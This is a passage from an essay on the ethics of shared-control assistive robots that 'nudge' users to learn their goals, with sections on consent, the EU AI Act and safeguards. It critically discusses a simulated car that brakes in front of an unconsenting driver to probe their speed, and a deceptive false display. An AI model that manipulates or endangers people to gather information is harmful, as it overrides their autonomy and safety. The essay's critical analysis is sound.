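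Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, found almost the opposite. Sixty people, split between two experiments, used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a moving bar while the computer removed part of their error. Automation increased their sense of control, which began to decline only when the computer removed more than 90% of the error. They weren't told about the help, but earlier work that Ueda and colleagues review found a similar benefit when people knew about it.

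People seem to experience assistance as their own skill when they keep acting and the result looks like what they were trying to do. But in the flight simulator study *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012), people felt less responsible for avoiding a collision as the autopilot took over more of the decision and its execution.

These experiments didn't test a nudge, but they give reasons to expect that one would feel bad. During the agent's turn, the user does nothing and the robot goes somewhere they weren't steering. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* suggests that feeling in control of a robot depends on whether it acts as the person predicted. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which people felt less agency when they had fewer actions to choose from. A user who expects the nudge and knows why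 it happens should mind it less.

Collier and colleagues propose tracking one part of this feeling during use by measuring the angle between the user's command and the robot's movement. If the user commands "right", the agent commands a 45° diagonal and the two are weighted equally, the angle is 22.5°. The measure would miss most of what is wrong with a nudge. During the agent's turn, there is no user command to compare with the movement. If the user hasn't noticed a mode switch, a puff meant as "right" registers as "up", the hand moves up, and the software records an angle of zero.

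Collier and colleagues warn that their results can't be applied directly to disabled people, whose sense of agency may differ, but the earlier studies they cite are consistent with those results. Over three weeks, people with spinal cord injuries were more satisfied with steering a robot manually than with full autonomy, even though full autonomy took much less effort. In a study of robot-assisted feeding, people with mobility impairments tended to prefer methods that took more effort but gave them more control. If such users value control this much, a faster trip with more interruptions may not be better for them.

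### Who pays for the information

A nudge burdens the user rather than the agent, even when the burden is small on average. The silences that hand control to the robot add six to eight seconds over four turns, not counting any movement. The nudged trips in the 2022 study were still shorter overall, so this objection is weak for the average participant.

This reply is weaker for people with the least reliable control. In the earlier example with even odds, a nudge had an expected loss of 2 and a guess 5. If someone's commands are misleading 25% of the time instead of 10% and take three times as much effort, and a wrong grasp still adds a loss of 10, the nudge has an expected loss of 3 + 2.5 = 5.5, which is worse than guessing. A system tuned on average results could therefore burden the users it was built to help.

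On the road, probing may burden someone other than the system's user. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, a simulated car alternates five seconds of watching with five seconds of probing to learn how fast the driver behind wants to go. If that speed is above a cut-off, such as 23 metres per second, the car brakes in front of the driver until they change lanes. The paper presents this as a service to drivers who would otherwise stay in the slower lane out of habit.

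The car's objective includes a safety term. Because the information term has an upper limit, a large enough weight on safety could stop any gain in information from outweighing a serious risk. But the researchers chose the weight by trial and error, which doesn't guarantee that it is large enough. A simulation without real drivers also can't show how someone would react to a car that brakes for no visible reason.

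The other driver never agreed to take part and may gain nothing. Human drivers also test each other, for example by edging forward at a junction, and most people accept this as part of driving. A fair limit would be to allow a car only the manoeuvres it would be entitled to make if it had nothing to learn. It could then edge into a reasonable gap in order to merge, but not brake to see what the driver behind does. Chen and colleagues' method, in which the car explores only as a careful human expert would, comes close to this rule.

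### Agreeing, and being able to refuse

The fourth premise is that the user would agree, which is weaker than the user having agreed. People who depend on an assistive robot may be unable to push the arm away and may have to refuse through the same breath tube that garbles their other commands. If they can't eat lunch without the assistance, leaving it on is weak evidence that they accept the nudges.

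The best answer is to ask the user beforehand. A therapist can explain the nudges and answer questions when setting up the robot, and the user can agree to them then, as patients agree in advance to let a physiotherapist move their limbs. This agreement is meaningful only if the user can later withdraw it without losing the rest of the help. The software allows this because the agent's blending doesn't depend on its nudges. Without them, the agent would wait when it was uncertain.

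Another useful test is whether a nudge would still work if the user knew about it. Sunstein holds that even officials with legitimate aims owe people transparency and should avoid manipulation. A contextual nudge can meet this standard because the user presses "up" when the cup is up, whether or not they know why the robot changed mode. A user who does know might even skip a detour and give a clearer command. The false display in the computing-cluster example cannot meet the standard because it works only if the user doesn't know it is false.

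### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits two practices that matter here:

- using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken
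- exploiting a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation in a way that materially distorts their behaviour

Both prohibitions apply only if the practice causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or someone else. They cover distortion whether it is the system's objective or only an effect, so good intentions are not a complete defence.

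An ordinary contextual nudge is probably well outside both prohibitions. The user can see the mode change, still chooses between the same cups, and loses only a few seconds if it goes wrong. A false display comes closer because it is deceptive, but getting the wrong computer or cup is not a significant harm. If the arm spills boiling coffee during its turn, the harm is significant, but it comes from the robot's movement rather than a distorted decision, so product safety rules fit better. The second prohibition becomes relevant if a supplier exploits someone's dependence on the arm, for instance by steering them into purchases they can't afford.

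*Reaching the last mile?* (2026), a paper on support chatbots for patients, sets a more demanding standard. It contrasts acceptable nudges with manipulation under six headings: respect for autonomy, transparency, truthfulness, proportionality, care with vulnerabilities and alignment with the user's goals. Asking a patient "would you like to start now or later?" about hand exercises is a nudge. Warning that recovery will fail without the exercises counts as manipulation, and so does telling the patient to do them without giving a reason.

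The paper presents such manipulation as excluded under the AI Act. That seems too strong for the last example, because a missing explanation wouldn't meet the Act's conditions on distortion and harm. The list is still useful as a design standard. A nudging arm makes no false claims and serves the user's goal, but an unexplained turn that the user can't refuse fails on autonomy and transparency. Most of the wrongs discussed here, such as wasted effort and lost control, are too small to fall under Article 5, so designers have to guard against them in other ways.

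### Safeguards

The most direct safeguard is to nudge only when the user asks, as in Gopinath and Argall's 2020 study. The user then agrees to every nudge, but has to make an extra press each time and know when the agent is confused. Displaying the agent's belief would help the user recognize that confusion.

Even a small nudge can cause an accident or be tedious to undo. Gopinath and colleagues kept each nudge small so that it wouldn't feel like a takeover. But on a table 50 cm wide, one cell of their grid would be 5 cm, which is enough to knock over a cup. A diagonal nudge of one cell also takes two movements and a mode switch to undo. The limit should therefore cover both the distance of a nudge and the number of commands needed to reverse it. It should also apply to the total over the whole trip, since ten small nudges can carry the hand across the table.

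Letting users choose the size of the nudges is a good idea, but many will keep the default. Collier and colleagues gave people a dial that set the agent's share of control and started at 50% on every trial. The average setting stayed at or near 50% in 53.6% of trials, and only 15.6% of trials contained a change large enough for people to notice. They suspect that steering left people little attention for the dial. The default is therefore itself a nudge in Thaler and Sunstein's sense, and the safest default is probably to leave nudging off until the user turns it on.

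Announcing a nudge makes it predictable, which should protect the sense of agency. In the 2022 study, a text display showed whose turn it was, and the edge of the screen changed from blue to red to remind people to hand over. A similar cue could show where the robot is about to go and which mode will be active. A full explanation each time would be too much. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* argues more generally that scrutinising every nudge would overtax people's attention. A sensible compromise is to explain the purpose once and use a short tone or light afterwards.

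A real arm also needs an interrupt. Any breath during the agent's turn should stop the arm, whatever the active mode, because a false stop wastes a few seconds and a missed one could burn someone. If the agent treats every stop as evidence about the goal, users can't refuse to be read without giving it more information about what they want. It can instead respond to a stop by nudging less, without updating its belief about which cup the user wants. This discards some information, but it lets people object for their own reasons.

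Users should also be able to state their goal at any time, for example by stepping through a short list of objects. When this is easy, the system has no reason to nudge them. Stating the goal should be optional, because answering through a breath tube takes effort and some people will prefer to just steer.

The last safeguard is to limit what the agent seeks to know. It should apply the value-of-information rule described earlier to every nudge, using benefits and drawbacks estimated for that user. Because the rule depends on the user model, the agent should stop nudging when people's responses don't match the model's predictions. A car needs a firmer limit, because no benefit to its passengers justifies putting another driver at risk. Its safety requirement should exclude unsafe probes from consideration, however much information they would provide.
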